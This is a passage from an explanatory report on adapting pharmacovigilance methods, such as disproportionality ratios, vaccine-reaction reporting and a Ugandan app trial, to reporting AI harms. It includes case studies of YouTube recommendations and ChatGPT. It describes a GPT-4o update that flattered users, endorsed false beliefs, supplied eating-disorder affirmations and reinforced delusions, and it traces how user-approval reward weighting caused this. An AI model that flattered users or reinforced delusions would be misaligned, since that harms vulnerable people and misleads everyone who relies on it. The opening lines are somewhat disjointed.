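Some researchers first subtract a small correction, which would give about 40 here. *The role of antipsychotics and other drugs on the development and progression*, a paper on a rare reaction to psychiatric medicines, does this. The 95% interval for the PRR runs from 2.1 to 4.2. Model X passes every test, and somebody should look into it.

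Suppose a newspaper runs a story about how rude X has become, and 200 users write in to complain about its tone. X now has 600 reports, of which 40 still concern doses, so the share falls to 6.7% and the PRR to 2.0. One more complaint about rudeness would take the PRR below the threshold, although X would be giving just as many wrong doses as before. The European rule would still flag X, because the lower end of the interval is still 1.4. If the story had been about doses and had prompted 40 extra reports of wrong doses, the PRR would have jumped to 5.5 without any change in the model.

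A fault in another model can also hide a fault in X. If model Y began to give wrong doses too, and its users sent 120 extra reports about them, the PRR for X would drop from 3.0 to 1.55. Statisticians call this masking. Repeating the calculation without Y corrects for it and is easy once somebody suspects Y.

The PRR also doesn't measure exposure. It would be the same whether the 40 people who reported wrong doses from X were among 50,000 users or 50 million. If all chatbots got doses wrong equally often, each would have a PRR of about 1, however many people they hurt. When a medicine has a high PRR, the European Medicines Agency calls the finding a "signal of disproportionate reporting", which is accurate because the reporting is what is out of proportion. An office could sensibly use the PRR for triage, but not to rank AI models by safety.

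### Splitting the reports by group

Early in 2021, soon after COVID-19 vaccination began, doctors in Israel described six men with a median age of 23 who had developed myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart muscle, after the Pfizer vaccine. Americans were sending similar cases to the Vaccine Adverse Event Reporting System (VAERS), which takes voluntary reports from patients and compulsory ones from manufacturers and health workers. Because the US government also counted doses, researchers could turn the reports into rates. *SARS-CoV-2 Related Myocarditis* gives these estimates of cases of myocarditis or pericarditis, a related inflammation of the sac around the heart, per million people after a second dose:

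| Age | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Under 30 | 40 | 4.2 |
| 30 and over | 2.4 | 1.0 |

If, for illustration, a quarter of the people vaccinated were under 30 and half of each age group were men, the overall rate would be about 7 per million. A regulator who had only that figure would have overestimated the risk to older men nearly threefold and underestimated the risk to young men about sixfold.

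The reports could have shown this sooner. *From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence* (2025) sets out a test that compares each group's share of the reports with its share of the people vaccinated, and updates the result with each new report. The researchers ran it on the VAERS myocarditis reports in the order they arrived, with 29 groups defined by age and sex. Depending on how strict they made it, the test flagged men aged 18 to 29 after 34 to 111 reports, which would have been between 22 February and 20 April 2021. It flagged boys aged 12 to 17 later, in May or June, because most of them could not get the vaccine until May. The researchers had the advantage of already knowing to look for myocarditis, whereas in 2021 it took doctors' case reports to draw attention to it.

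The same method puts small communities at a disadvantage. When two groups are harmed at the same rate, the test will usually flag the larger one first because its reports accumulate faster. Speakers of a minority language would therefore tend to wait longest to be flagged.

Nor does a flag reveal how many people in a group were harmed. *From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence* derives the relation

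harm rate = (s − f) / (t − f)

where s is the group's share of reports divided by its share of the people exposed. The letter t stands for how much more often harmed members of the group report than the average person does, and f for the same figure among its unharmed members. Suppose a group sends 1.5 times its share of reports and f is 1. If t is 2, half the group has been harmed. If t is 5,001, the figure is one in 10,000. Nobody can work out t and f from the reports alone, so the office would have to find out by other means, such as checking a sample of people who did not report.

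Alami, Villeneuve and colleagues (2023), in *Myocarditis and Pericarditis Post-mRNA COVID-19 Vaccination*, calculated PRRs from 900,737 VAERS reports. For the two mRNA vaccines together, the PRR for myocarditis and pericarditis was 1.58 after the first dose, 3.61 after the second and 0.97 after the fourth, so the dose mattered as well as age and sex. The second-dose PRR was higher for Pfizer (4.39) than for Moderna (2.62), although several earlier studies had found the greater risk with Moderna. Pfizer's vaccine was more widely used and was in the news when the first cases appeared, and Alami and colleagues warn that such attention can distort a comparison between brands. Comparing two chatbots by their complaints would have the same problem.

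Splitting the invented reports on model X by language could change the result. Suppose 100 of the original 400 reports came from people who used X in Swahili, and 30 of those concerned wrong doses, compared with 10 of the other 300. X would then have a PRR of 9.0 in Swahili and 1.0 in other languages, where wrong doses would be no more common among its reports than among those on other models. The office should then compare the Swahili reports on X with Swahili reports on other models, since all of them might do badly in Swahili.

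Reports also need to be checked. Of 1,991 myocarditis reports to VAERS, 1,626 met the medical definition of the condition, according to *The COVID-19 pandemic in children and young people during 2022–24*. That is a good result for a system that accepts reports from anyone, probably in large part because doctors can test for myocarditis.

### Vaccine reports mistaken for proof

In February 2023 Joseph Ladapo, the surgeon general of Florida, issued a health alert about mRNA COVID-19 vaccines. VAERS reports from Florida had risen by 1,700% after the vaccines arrived, while vaccinations had risen by 400%, and Ladapo treated the difference as a sign of danger. The heads of the two federal agencies that run VAERS replied in March that this interpretation was incorrect and misleading.

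Ladapo had at least accounted for the number of vaccinations. An increase of 1,700% means 18 times as many reports, and an increase of 400% means five times as many vaccinations, so there were 3.6 times as many reports per vaccination. But the number of reports per vaccination is the harm rate multiplied by the reporting rate, and the reporting rate had certainly changed. Clinicians had to report deaths and other serious events after a COVID-19 vaccination whatever they thought the cause was, and the public was watching for side effects. The mRNA vaccines did cause myocarditis in some young men, but researchers established that by comparing vaccinated people with others, or the same people at different times. The rise in total reports did not show what caused the reported events.

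### How much goes unreported

The best-known estimate of under-reporting comes from Hazell and colleagues' review of 37 studies in 12 countries, and both Buabeng and colleagues and Aung and colleagues cite it. In the median study, 94% of adverse drug reactions went unreported, and the middle half of the studies ranged from 82% to 98%. At 82%, each report represents between five and six reactions, and at 98% it represents 50. An office therefore can't estimate the true number of reactions by multiplying its reports by a standard factor.

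Severe reactions are also underreported. Aung and colleagues describe a Canadian study of toxic epidermal necrolysis, an often fatal reaction in which the skin comes away in sheets. Canada had 674 episodes over six years, and the national monitoring programme received reports of 4% of them.

Suspected drug reactions can fail to reach national authorities even when health workers record them. In the Ghanaian district of Ho, health workers recorded about 1,200 suspected reactions between 2015 and 2019, but only 36 reached the national centre. Nearly all the others stopped at the municipal health office. If the office had passed them on, the district would have met the WHO's target of 200 reports per million people in every one of those years. The missing reports came from mass programmes, such as deworming in schools and the distribution of ivermectin, a medicine against parasitic worms, so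 the national database lacked reports on those programmes in particular. An AI reporting scheme that relies on a ministry or a school district to forward complaints could lose them in the same way. The remedy would be a clerk with a deadline for forwarding them rather than a publicity campaign.

Costa, Abeijon and colleagues (2023), in *Factors associated with underreporting of adverse drug reactions by patients*, reviewed 13 studies, five of them from Africa. People who had more education, earned more or lived in towns were more likely to report reactions or to intend to. The most common reason for not reporting was that patients didn't know about the reaction or didn't know they could report it. Officials from African drug-safety centres told Sabblah and colleagues about other obstacles, including illiteracy, language and patients' fear of reprisals from the people who treat them.

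In October 2023, the WHO's African Region had roughly a seventh of the world's population but had contributed only 1.1% of the reports in VigiBase (415,688 of 36,534,640). Its share was 0.88% in 2015, according to *Pharmacovigilance processes in low- and middle-income countries* (Menang, van Eeuwijk and colleagues, 2025). The number of African reports had quadrupled since then, but the number from the rest of the world had grown nearly as fast. Databases of AI incidents have a similar gap. Reporting is also uneven within the continent. Sabblah and colleagues analysed 3,923 reports of medication errors from Africa and found that 99% came from Morocco, Egypt and South Africa.

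More reports would help only if somebody analysed them. Menang and colleagues surveyed 50 specialists in 34 low- and middle-income countries. All had working procedures for collecting reports, but only 54% had procedures for detecting signals and 28% for weighing a medicine's benefits against its risks. Half did not know what proportion of their reports had been analysed. Most safety decisions in these countries followed decisions in richer ones, which is reasonable for medicines used the same way everywhere but fails for those against malaria or Ebola, which rich countries hardly use. Local analysis can work. Eritrea, for example, published a signal about movement disorders in children and young adults who took a common malaria treatment.

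### The Uganda trial

In 2018 Uganda adopted dolutegravir as its preferred HIV medicine, and by August 2019 about 348,000 people were taking it. The trial's published plan, *Effectiveness of the Med Safety mobile application* (Kiguba, Mwebaza and colleagues, 2022), shows that few reactions to the drug were reported to the national drug-safety centre. Serious neuropsychiatric effects alone occur in about 1.7% of patients, which would be some 5,900 people, but the centre received 109 reports of reactions of any kind in a year. Health workers blamed a shortage of paper forms, a lack of computers with internet access and getting no replies.

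Med Safety is a free phone app meant to remove some of these obstacles. A health worker can complete a report offline, and the phone sends it once connected. The centre can send safety alerts back through the app.

Kiguba, Ndagije and colleagues (2025) tested the Med Safety app in a randomised trial, described in *Adverse drug reaction reporting with the Med Safety app in Uganda*. They assigned 382 health facilities that treat people with HIV to one of two groups, and 367 took part, with 2,464 health workers. Pharmacists visited both groups, trained the staff to recognise and report reactions on paper and online, and left posters and brochures. Both groups got monthly reminders by text message and WhatsApp for six months. Staff at 184 facilities also learned to use the app, while staff at the other 183 did not. The trial therefore measured what the app added to training, but it could not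 measure the effect of the training itself because both groups received it.

The researchers counted reports per 100,000 person-months, where one person-month is one patient taking dolutegravir for a month. Follow-up lasted a median of about 38 months.

| Reports per 100,000 person-months | Without the app | With the app | Rate ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All reactions | 5.9 | 10.6 | 1.73 (1.26–2.37) |
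| Reactions to dolutegravir | 2.2 | 4.4 | 1.92 (1.42–2.60) |
| Non-serious reactions | 3.2 | 6.5 | 1.97 (1.51–2.59) |
| Serious reactions | 3.2 | 4.0 | 1.22 (0.83–1.78) |

The app clearly increased reporting, but mostly of minor reactions. Kiguba and colleagues suggest that health workers report serious reactions by whatever means they have, so an easier method adds little. The Canadian figure of 4% makes that hard to believe as a general rule. The trial also leaves open whether the app affects reporting of serious reactions, because the interval for them ranges from a modest fall to a rise of over three-quarters.

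The absolute numbers are small. At these rates, a facility with 900 patients on dolutegravir, about the median, would send one report every 10 or 11 months with the app and one every 19 months without it. Of the 367 facilities, 205 sent no report at all. The share that sent at least one was 48% with the app and 40% without, so much of the gain must have come from facilities sending more reports each, rather than from more facilities reporting. This is discouraging for reducing coverage bias, because a tool that mostly helps places that already report can leave the gaps in coverage unfilled.

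The app's effect continued after the reminders ended. Facilities with the app reported 2.51 times as often as those without while the reminders were going out, and 2.03 times as often in the following six months. Over the second year, the ratio was 3.42. The later ratios compare two groups that had both stopped receiving reminders, so reporting could have fallen in both. For dolutegravir alone, the ratio dropped from 2.84 to 1.55 after the reminders ended, and the second figure was statistically compatible with no effect. The ratio for the whole trial was 1.73, lower than in either of the first two years. This is consistent with the app's advantage shrinking later, although the yearly figures came from a somewhat different set of facilities.

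Report quality was a weakness. Two of the researchers reviewed a random 30% of the serious reports. Most had the four minimum items, but many lacked the date the reaction began, how it ended, or when the patient had started the medicine, which makes it difficult to judge whether the medicine caused the reaction. The trial has not yet published a comparison of these details in app and paper reports, so it is unclear whether the app made reports easier to use.

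Even so, the 3,622 reports, roughly 1,100 a year, were enough to reveal a side effect of dolutegravir, though they would be a poor count of side effects overall. High blood sugar made up 40% of the serious reactions to the drug, and Menang and colleagues list it among the signals that emerged from lower-income countries.

Kiguba and colleagues point out that apps are passive, since they make reporting easier for people who already want to report. Programmes that combined several measures have raised reporting up to 14-fold, though from very low levels. A smaller trial in Laos found a tenfold gain from an app, but it compared only two hospitals over four months, so differences between the hospitals could explain the gain.

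### What transfers to AI

The four minimum items have direct counterparts in a field report about AI: who is reporting, who was affected, which system was involved and what happened. A rural clinic could use an offline form to report a faulty chatbot as well as a problem with a medicine. The PRR would work too, but only if everyone filed the same fault under the same heading. Drug regulators share a dictionary of about 25,000 standard terms for symptoms and reactions, and AI has no vocabulary that is as widely accepted. In the invented example, if half of model X's 40 dose reports had been filed under "factual error" and reports on other models had been filed correctly, the PRR would have been 1.5 and the office would have missed the signal.

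Dolutegravir is the same molecule wherever and whenever it is taken, but a chatbot may change several times in the months it takes to collect 40 reports. Reports on an old version may describe a fault that the developer has already fixed, or make a new fault harder to detect. Users often can't tell which version they had, but the date of the conversation would identify it if the developer published the dates of its updates. Without those dates, an outside office would be mixing reports about what are in effect different products.

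A doctor can seldom give a patient a suspect medicine again to see whether the reaction returns, but an engineer can ask a chatbot the same question a thousand times without harming anyone. The engineer needs the exact wording, and Dai and colleagues note that a report may not include the transcript or other details required to reproduce a fault. Because chatbots vary their answers, the engineer may also need to repeat the question many times. If a wrong dose appears in 2% of replies, an engineer who tries ten times has an 82% chance of missing it, and it takes about 150 attempts to have a 95% chance of seeing it.

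All the reports in the Uganda trial came from health workers. They had seen the patient, knew what the medicine normally does and had received two hours of training, yet fewer than half the facilities reported anything. A parent who asks a chatbot about a child's fever at home has no prescriber. If the child gets worse, the parent may blame the fever, and a nurse who later treats the child may never learn that a chatbot was involved. A clinic could add a question about AI advice to its intake form, as doctors ask about herbal remedies.

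Reports of harm from a public chatbot also come without a record of how many people used it. The researchers in Uganda could calculate rates because every facility knew how many of its patients were on dolutegravir, and American scientists could do so for myocarditis because the government had counted vaccinations by age and sex. Only the developer of a public chatbot has equivalent figures, and it may not know how many users asked about medicines. Deployers are better placed. For example, a hospital that uses an AI scribe knows how many consultations it recorded. Manufacturers of AI medical devices, on which some regulators already take reports, know how many they have sold. A scheme for public chatbots would have to ask developers for monthly counts of users by country, language and model version, which they could release without disclosing any conversations.

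## Faults that users found in YouTube and ChatGPT

Users of a public service can record their own use of it, even when the company won't publish the figures. Mozilla, the organisation behind the Firefox browser, studied YouTube this way in 2020 and 2021. Volunteers reported videos they regretted watching, and their browsers sent Mozilla a count of all the videos they watched, a measure of exposure that most reporting schemes lack. In 2025, an OpenAI update made ChatGPT flatter its users. They had no such reporting scheme, so they complained on social media, and OpenAI withdrew the update within days. The company took months to act on reports that some people were losing touch with reality during long conversations with ChatGPT.

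### Counting regrets on YouTube

YouTube's software chooses which videos to suggest to each viewer, and a YouTube executive said in 2018 that these suggestions drove at least 70% of viewing time. Outsiders had no official way to study the choices. Mozilla's *YouTube Regrets* (2021) describes the tool that Mozilla built instead, a browser extension named RegretsReporter. It worked like this:

1. A volunteer who regretted a video clicked the extension's icon, which opened a form.
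2. The volunteer could pick a category, rate how bad the video was and add a comment. Mozilla deliberately left "regret" undefined, so that people could report whatever had bothered them.
3. The extension sent the form with the video's title, its view count and the route by which the volunteer had reached it, such as a search or a recommendation. Mozilla worked out the country from the volunteer's internet address.
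4. Volunteers could also send a trail of up to five YouTube pages that they had opened in the previous five hours.
5. In the background, the extension counted how many videos each volunteer watched, without recording which ones.

Between July 2020 and May 2021, 37,380 people in 190 countries took part. Only 1,662 of them, about 4%, ever sent a report, and their 3,362 reports came from 91 countries. The other volunteers were still useful, because their viewing went into the denominator:

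regret rate = reported videos ÷ videos watched × 10,000

Volunteers who forgot they had installed the extension would keep watching without reporting, which would lower the reporting rate. Mozilla therefore stopped counting a volunteer's viewing after 56 days without a report. It also excluded two volunteers who had filed 231 and 109 reports, when the next most active had filed 65.

| Videos that volunteers watched | Regrets per 10,000 |
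|---|---|
| Found through search | 9.6 |
| Recommended by YouTube | 13.9 |
| In countries where English is the main language | 11.0 (95% interval 10.4–11.7) |
| In countries with another main language | 17.5 (95% interval 16.8–18.3) |

Recommended videos accounted for 71% of the reports. In 43.3% of the cases with a usable record of what the volunteer had been watching, the recommended video was unrelated to it. YouTube recommended a video attacking the moderator of a Trump debate to one volunteer who had been watching an Art Garfunkel song.

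The gap of about 60% between countries is the most important finding for coverage and the hardest to interpret. The number of reports per video viewed depends on both how often people see harmful videos and how often they report them. Suppose regrettable videos made up 1% of viewing everywhere. If volunteers reported 11% of them in English-speaking countries and 17.5% elsewhere, the results would match Mozilla's figures exactly. Mozilla acknowledged that cultural differences in reporting could be part of the explanation, but thought YouTube had a bigger problem outside English. There was some reason to think so, because YouTube first limited "borderline" videos, which come close to breaking its rules, in the United States and other English-speaking countries, and took more than two years to extend the limits to every market.

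Mozilla's volunteers reported roughly one in ten of the rule-breaking videos they saw on YouTube, if they saw such videos as often as the average viewer, even though they had installed the extension to report videos. A team of 41 research assistants at the University of Exeter reviewed 1,141 of the reports against YouTube's rules, and Mozilla estimated from their judgments that 12.2% of the reported videos should not have been on YouTube or in its recommendations. Applying that share to the reporting rate for recommended videos gives about 1.7 per 10,000. YouTube's published estimate was that about 17 in every 10,000 views were of videos that broke its rules.

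Poorer countries probably had little influence on the results. Brazil, Germany and France had the highest reporting rates, and Mozilla showed only countries with enough data for a reasonable estimate. A country whose volunteers had watched 5,000 videos might send nine reports, and the 95% interval for its rate would be about 8 to 34 per 10,000 videos, which includes both the English and the non-English average. A browser extension also can't record what people watch in YouTube's phone app, and in many low-resource regions a phone is the only device people have.

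YouTube replied that it had made more than 30 changes in the previous year to reduce harmful recommendations, and that recommended borderline videos made up well under 1% of viewing. Mozilla's figures are consistent with this, since even its highest rates were around 0.2%. But people watched a billion hours of YouTube a day, and 0.1% of that is a million hours.

In 2022 Mozilla published *Does This Button Work?*, an experiment in which the extension gave 22,722 volunteers a button for rejecting a video. Depending on the volunteer's group, a click triggered one of YouTube's own controls, such as "Not interested" or "Don't recommend channel", or did nothing. Mozilla then checked how often YouTube kept recommending similar videos. "Don't recommend channel" prevented 43% of unwanted recommendations, and "Not interested" only 11%. YouTube objected that it had not designed the controls to block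 whole topics, because that could create echo chambers. The experiment is still better evidence than the regret rates, because it compared people who used the controls with similar volunteers who clicked a button that did nothing.

These figures describe YouTube as it was several years ago. But RegretsReporter's design had an advantage over later reporting about chatbots, because it measured how much its volunteers had used the product.

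### The ChatGPT update of April 2025

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear. In April 2025 OpenAI released a version of GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, that was so blatantly sycophantic that the company withdrew it. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) gives most of the timeline. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) adds the version names, HH and GG, from interviews with more than 40 current and former employees.

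| Date in 2025 | What happened |
|---|---|
| Late March | OpenAI releases the version known internally as GG |
| Thursday 24 April | It begins to roll out the next version, HH |
| Friday 25 April | The rollout is complete, and chief executive Sam Altman announces a better "personality" |
| Sunday 27 April | OpenAI decides to withdraw HH and, late that night, changes the standing instructions that ChatGPT receives before each chat |
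| Monday 28 April | It starts to restore GG, which takes about 24 hours |
| Tuesday 29 April | It publishes a first explanation |
| Friday 2 May | It publishes a much fuller one |

Users had started complaining right away. One jokingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and ChatGPT replied that it had potential. According to *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, another user pretended to have an eating disorder and asked for affirmations celebrating hunger pangs, which ChatGPT supplied. Dai and colleagues collected posts showing the chatbot endorsing conspiracy theories and a flat earth, as well as posts in which users said it had become worse at quantitative work.

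Dai and colleagues connect this to what Shen and colleagues named "everyday algorithm auditing" in 2021, in which ordinary people notice a fault in a system, post it, and learn from the replies whether others see it too. These people know things from their own jobs and backgrounds that a company's testers may not. Unlike the users Shen and colleagues described, many of the ChatGPT users wrote prompts that were deliberate traps no one would write in normal use, so their posts worked as amateur safety testing. The traps made the fault very clear, but they make the posts a poor guide to how often ordinary users got harmful replies.

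Before the release, OpenAI scored candidate models on sets of standard questions, and the behaviour scores were generally fine. It then ran an A/B test, giving a small share of users the new version, HH, and comparing their ratings and habits with everyone else's. According to four employees, users preferred HH's answers and were more likely to come back daily. The safety checks that could block a release mainly covered malicious users and high-stakes subjects such as suicide, and none measured sycophancy.

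The model's training caused the flattery. During training, a model writes answers, the company scores them with several reward signals, and high-scoring answers become more likely. For this update, OpenAI added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI's first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributed the problem to too much weight on short-term feedback. In a second explanation, OpenAI added that several changes, each of which had looked beneficial alone, had together weakened the main signal that kept flattery in check.

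Suppose an honest answer scores 0.8 on the main signal and 0.5 on users' approval, while a flattering one scores 0.6 and 0.9. Giving more weight to approval can then make the flattering answer score higher overall.

| Weight on main signal / approval | Honest answer | Flattering answer |
|---|---|---|
| 80% / 20% | 0.74 | 0.66 |
| 60% / 40% | 0.68 | 0.72 |

With the second set of weights, training favours the flattering answer, even though the model's abilities and the users' tastes are the same. This also explains how users could like HH in the trial and hate it in public. The trial measured clicks, and users may give a thumbs-up to the first compliment but find the twentieth tiresome.

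In its second explanation, OpenAI promised to treat behaviour problems, including those of personality, deception and unreliability, as reasons to block a release, even when the numbers from trials look good. It said it would add tests for sycophancy, give more weight to hands-on testing, consider an "alpha" phase in which volunteers try a model early and give feedback, and announce even small updates with their known limitations. It had not announced this update in advance because it expected the change to be subtle. The developer Simon Willison had called the first explanation "relatively thin", but he compared the second to a good report on a service outage (Willison 2025, *2nd May 2025*).

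### What OpenAI already knew

It's tempting to say that the users found what the company had missed. That is only partly true.

| Fact | Position inside OpenAI before the release |
|---|---|
| Chatbots can learn to flatter | Known. OpenAI's published rules for its models discouraged it, and staff had discussed the risk in GPT-4o |
| This version's manner was off | Known. Testers had raised it before the release |
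| Some users were having strange, intense conversations | Known from emails since March, but nobody had counted them |
| The combined changes had weakened the main reward signal | Unknown until staff investigated afterwards |
| How many conversations showed delusions or distress | Unknown, because the company was not searching for them |

A member of the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that HH had "felt off", and three employees said that the team had opened a channel to discuss HH's sycophancy. OpenAI, however, says that its testers mostly objected to tone and style and did not explicitly flag sycophancy. The company chose favourable data from a trial over the judgment of a few experienced people, and has since called this the wrong decision.

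OpenAI could also have tested for sycophancy. Anthropic had developed a test for it in 2022, and OpenAI had started work on its own but had not made it part of the release process.

Testers had already noticed the fault, but users showed that it was serious, which the testers had been unable to do. Because users complained in public, the company couldn't weigh their complaints against a rise in daily use. OpenAI says that it was also watching internal signals that weekend, so the posts may not have been the only reason for the decision. But earlier internal signals had favoured HH, and nobody has described one that became unfavourable before users complained.

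The public pressure also ended too soon. GG, the version OpenAI restored, was sycophantic too. Altman wrote that "the last couple of" updates had this fault, but GG was better at mathematics, science and coding than the version before it, and OpenAI didn't want to lose that. The jokes stopped, and hundreds of millions of people went back to a less comical version of the same problem. Some users noticed, and one complained in a post on OpenAI's forum, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o (the ChatGPT version)*, that the company's explanation avoided the main concern and that ChatGPT was calling people brilliant and even divine.

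### Slow reports of delusions

The first warnings of a worse problem came before HH existed. In March 2025, Altman and other OpenAI leaders received emails from people who said that ChatGPT understood them as nobody ever had and was explaining the mysteries of the universe to them. Altman forwarded the messages to colleagues. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that this brought the behaviour to the company's attention.

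Unlike most field reports, these reached the top of a company that could change the product. But OpenAI's investigators were looking for fraud, foreign influence operations and child abuse material, not psychological distress, so the company could not tell whether the dozen strange emails were isolated cases or examples of a common problem.

Dai and colleagues analysed Reddit's ChatGPT forum and found that posts about therapy, companionship and emotional support appeared to grow substantially after GPT-4o came out in May 2024. They calculated that an observer could have seen the trend almost as it happened. A year after the release, OpenAI wrote that people's use of ChatGPT for deeply personal advice had not been a primary focus. Forum posts can't show how many people used ChatGPT in these ways or how many came to harm, but they would have been a good reason to investigate.

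In 2020 Gretchen Krueger, a policy researcher at OpenAI, tested an earlier model with questions about eating disorders and suicidal thoughts, and it sometimes gave disturbing, detailed guidance. OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology later ran a month-long study of 981 people who used ChatGPT daily. The heaviest users had the worst mental and social outcomes on average, although lonely people may also use it more.

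Étienne Brisson, a Canadian whose relative had been through such a crisis, searched Reddit forums and academic papers and emailed experts. He then set up a website, the Human Line Project, where people affected by these conversations could describe their experiences anonymously through a form, as Futurism reported. The project also became a support group. It had about 200 members in January 2026 according to Michigan Public (2026), while The Hustle's *Meet the guys you call when AI breaks your brain* puts the figure at about 400, of whom some 20 attend the meetings each week. Some people came to early meetings to mock, so the group now vets its members. One member, Allan Brooks, a Toronto recruiter whom ChatGPT had persuaded that he had invented a formula that could break the internet, became the project's first employee.

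Brooks sorts the delusions he has seen into those about mathematics and science, spiritual ones, and persecutory ones, in which the chatbot takes the user's side in a personal conflict. These are useful leads for a developer, but the group's size is not a reliable measure of how common such delusions are, because membership depends heavily on news coverage. For example, a man named James, now a moderator, found the group through a newspaper article.

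Some people complained to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, which keeps a database of complaints for investigators. The database held about 200 complaints about AI companies when FedScoop published *Consumer complaints to FTC on AI tools*. Only a few concern mental health. *Chatbots Lead Users Into Rabbit Holes* counts seven about delusions or paranoia, the first from March 2025. Gizmodo obtained the text of several complaints through a records request. A person in Utah reported that ChatGPT was advising their son not to take his medication and telling him that his parents were dangerous.

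People experiencing a delusion may well contact somebody, but not to complain. *First Episode Mania with Delusions of Grandeur and Reference* (Østergaard, 2026) describes a man in his twenties who used ChatGPT intensively for eight weeks, at first for his master's thesis. He came to believe that he belonged to an international resistance movement and could predict the stock market well enough to protect Europe from the American tariffs of April 2025. ChatGPT consistently reinforced the idea, and he wrote to several politicians about it. Seven months after leaving hospital he was well and working full time.

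This is an excellent field report. Doctors had examined him, found no physical illness or drug use, and established that neither he nor his family had a history of mental illness. Even so, mania often first appears at about his age, and talking to a chatbot day and night can be an early symptom as well as a cause. The report also took until August 2026 to appear, about sixteen months after the events, and by then GPT-4o was no longer ChatGPT's default model.

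By November 2025 the New York Times had found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine of them had been hospitalized and three had died. In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a California teenager who had killed himself in April after discussing suicide with ChatGPT for weeks, sued OpenAI. The company then acknowledged that its safeguards could "degrade" in long conversations.

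### OpenAI's own count

OpenAI published its first estimates of the scale of the problem on 27 October 2025, some seven months after the emails. According to OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), in a given week:

- about 0.07% of users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania;
- about 0.15% had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent;
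- about 0.15% showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT.

ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users at the time, so the first figure comes to 560,000 people and each of the others to 1.2 million, with some overlap. The FTC had received seven complaints about delusions or paranoia. If ChatGPT had made things worse for only one in a thousand of the 560,000, that would be 560 people in a single week, and seven complaints would equal about 1% of that number.

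The 560,000 figure is uncertain. OpenAI warned that rare conditions are hard to count, because even an accurate detector flags many healthy people. For example, if the true share were 0.02%, a detector that caught 80% of those people and wrongly flagged 0.05% of everyone else would flag 1.6 people correctly and 5 wrongly out of every 10,000 users. The company would then report 0.07%. A detector that missed most cases could instead make the reported share too low. The figure also doesn't show how many people ChatGPT harmed, because some people with psychosis would use it whatever it said to them. But it gives a rough idea of how many vulnerable people the company was serving, which could not be learned from the emails in March.

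In August 2025, OpenAI also replaced GPT-4o as the default with GPT-5, which was less flattering and pushed back more against delusional ideas. By October, an improved version of GPT-5 met OpenAI's standards 92% of the time on more than 1,000 difficult mental health conversations, compared with 27% for the August version. OpenAI had picked these conversations because its models handled them badly, so the scores don't measure performance in ordinary use. The company also added emotional reliance and mental health emergencies other than suicide to the tests it runs before every release.

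Some users also complained that GPT-5 was cold, and a few felt they had lost a friend. In October the head of ChatGPT told staff that the safer version was not connecting with users, and the company soon let people choose a friendlier personality. Anyone who judged the models by the number of complaints might have concluded that GPT-5 was the more harmful one.

In February 2026, OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) announced tests that simulate long conversations about mental health. In May, OpenAI introduced safety summaries, which are notes on earlier worrying chats, but they do not cover delusions. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny team that can't keep up with the disturbing messages it is supposed to review.

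The courts have become the main place where such reports get an answer. A California court has combined several of the mental health lawsuits into one proceeding. Florida's attorney general sued OpenAI on 1 June 2026. Eight more states sued in October, accusing ChatGPT of giving dangerous medical advice and exposing vulnerable users to harmful conversations, as Levy (2026) reported in *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults*. These are accusations, and OpenAI has asked the public to wait for the facts to come out in court. A lawsuit can force a company to hand over conversations that no outside researcher could get, but it is a slow and expensive way to report a fault, and hardly anyone in a low-resource region could use it.

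The US Government Accountability Office, which investigates for Congress, noted in *AI Chatbots and Mental Health* on 20 November 2026 that nearly a fifth of Americans aged 12 to 21 reported having used a chatbot for mental health advice in 2025. Surveys can measure this kind of exposure without the developer's help.

### Why the joke travelled faster

It took OpenAI three days to withdraw an update that made ChatGPT flatter users, but a count of users' delusions took months. Part of the reason is that a fault affecting more people produces more posts. ChatGPT had about 500 million weekly users in April 2025. If one affected user in 100,000 posts about a fault, a fault that affects everybody produces 5,000 posts. One that affects only 30,000 people who ask about crop diseases in a particular language produces 0.3 on average, so probably none. One in six of those people would have to post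 to match the 5,000.

The flattery was also very easy to check. Anyone who saw the post about the cereal café could confirm it within a minute by typing in a bad idea of their own and getting a similar answer. A delusion can take weeks and hundreds of messages to develop, so nobody can reproduce one from a screenshot. The fault affecting farmers would be easy to reproduce, but only for readers who know the language and enough about crops to see that the answer is wrong. The farmers themselves might not notice the error until the harvest.

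People could also post about the flattery without harm to themselves, because they were making fun of a product. Someone who describes their own breakdown, or a son's, gives up a good deal of privacy and may meet disbelief or ridicule, as the Human Line Project did. Shen and colleagues' account of everyday auditing can't show how often such reports go unnoticed, because they chose cases that had already become well known.

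More posts from small groups would help only if somebody weighed them differently. *Bad If True*, from the American product-testing organisation Consumer Reports, points out that the usual methods fail for products that behave differently for each user, because a laboratory may be unable to reproduce what one person saw and a survey of the whole population tends to miss harm to a small group. It takes up a proposal by the researchers Nathan Matias and Amy Orben for a public list of possible harms, ordered by priority. A severe problem could be listed on early evidence, before anyone had confirmed it, and entries would move up, down or off the list as more evidence arrived. The idea comes from the regulation of chemicals.

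A list like that would need rules against campaigns by competitors and pranksters, and someone would have to decide what counts as severe. But it would separate how bad a harm might be from how many people are talking about it. In the spring of 2025, a parent's report that a chatbot was telling their son to stop his medication would have ranked well above the soggy cereal example.

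## AI tools in clinics

Clinicians are better placed than most ChatGPT users to report a faulty AI tool. They can recognise harm, they often see the patient again, and in the United States the law requires reports about some of the AI they use. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had authorised 950 medical devices with AI functions by August 2024. Reports about these devices go into the same database as reports about stents and hip implants.

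### AI devices in MAUDE

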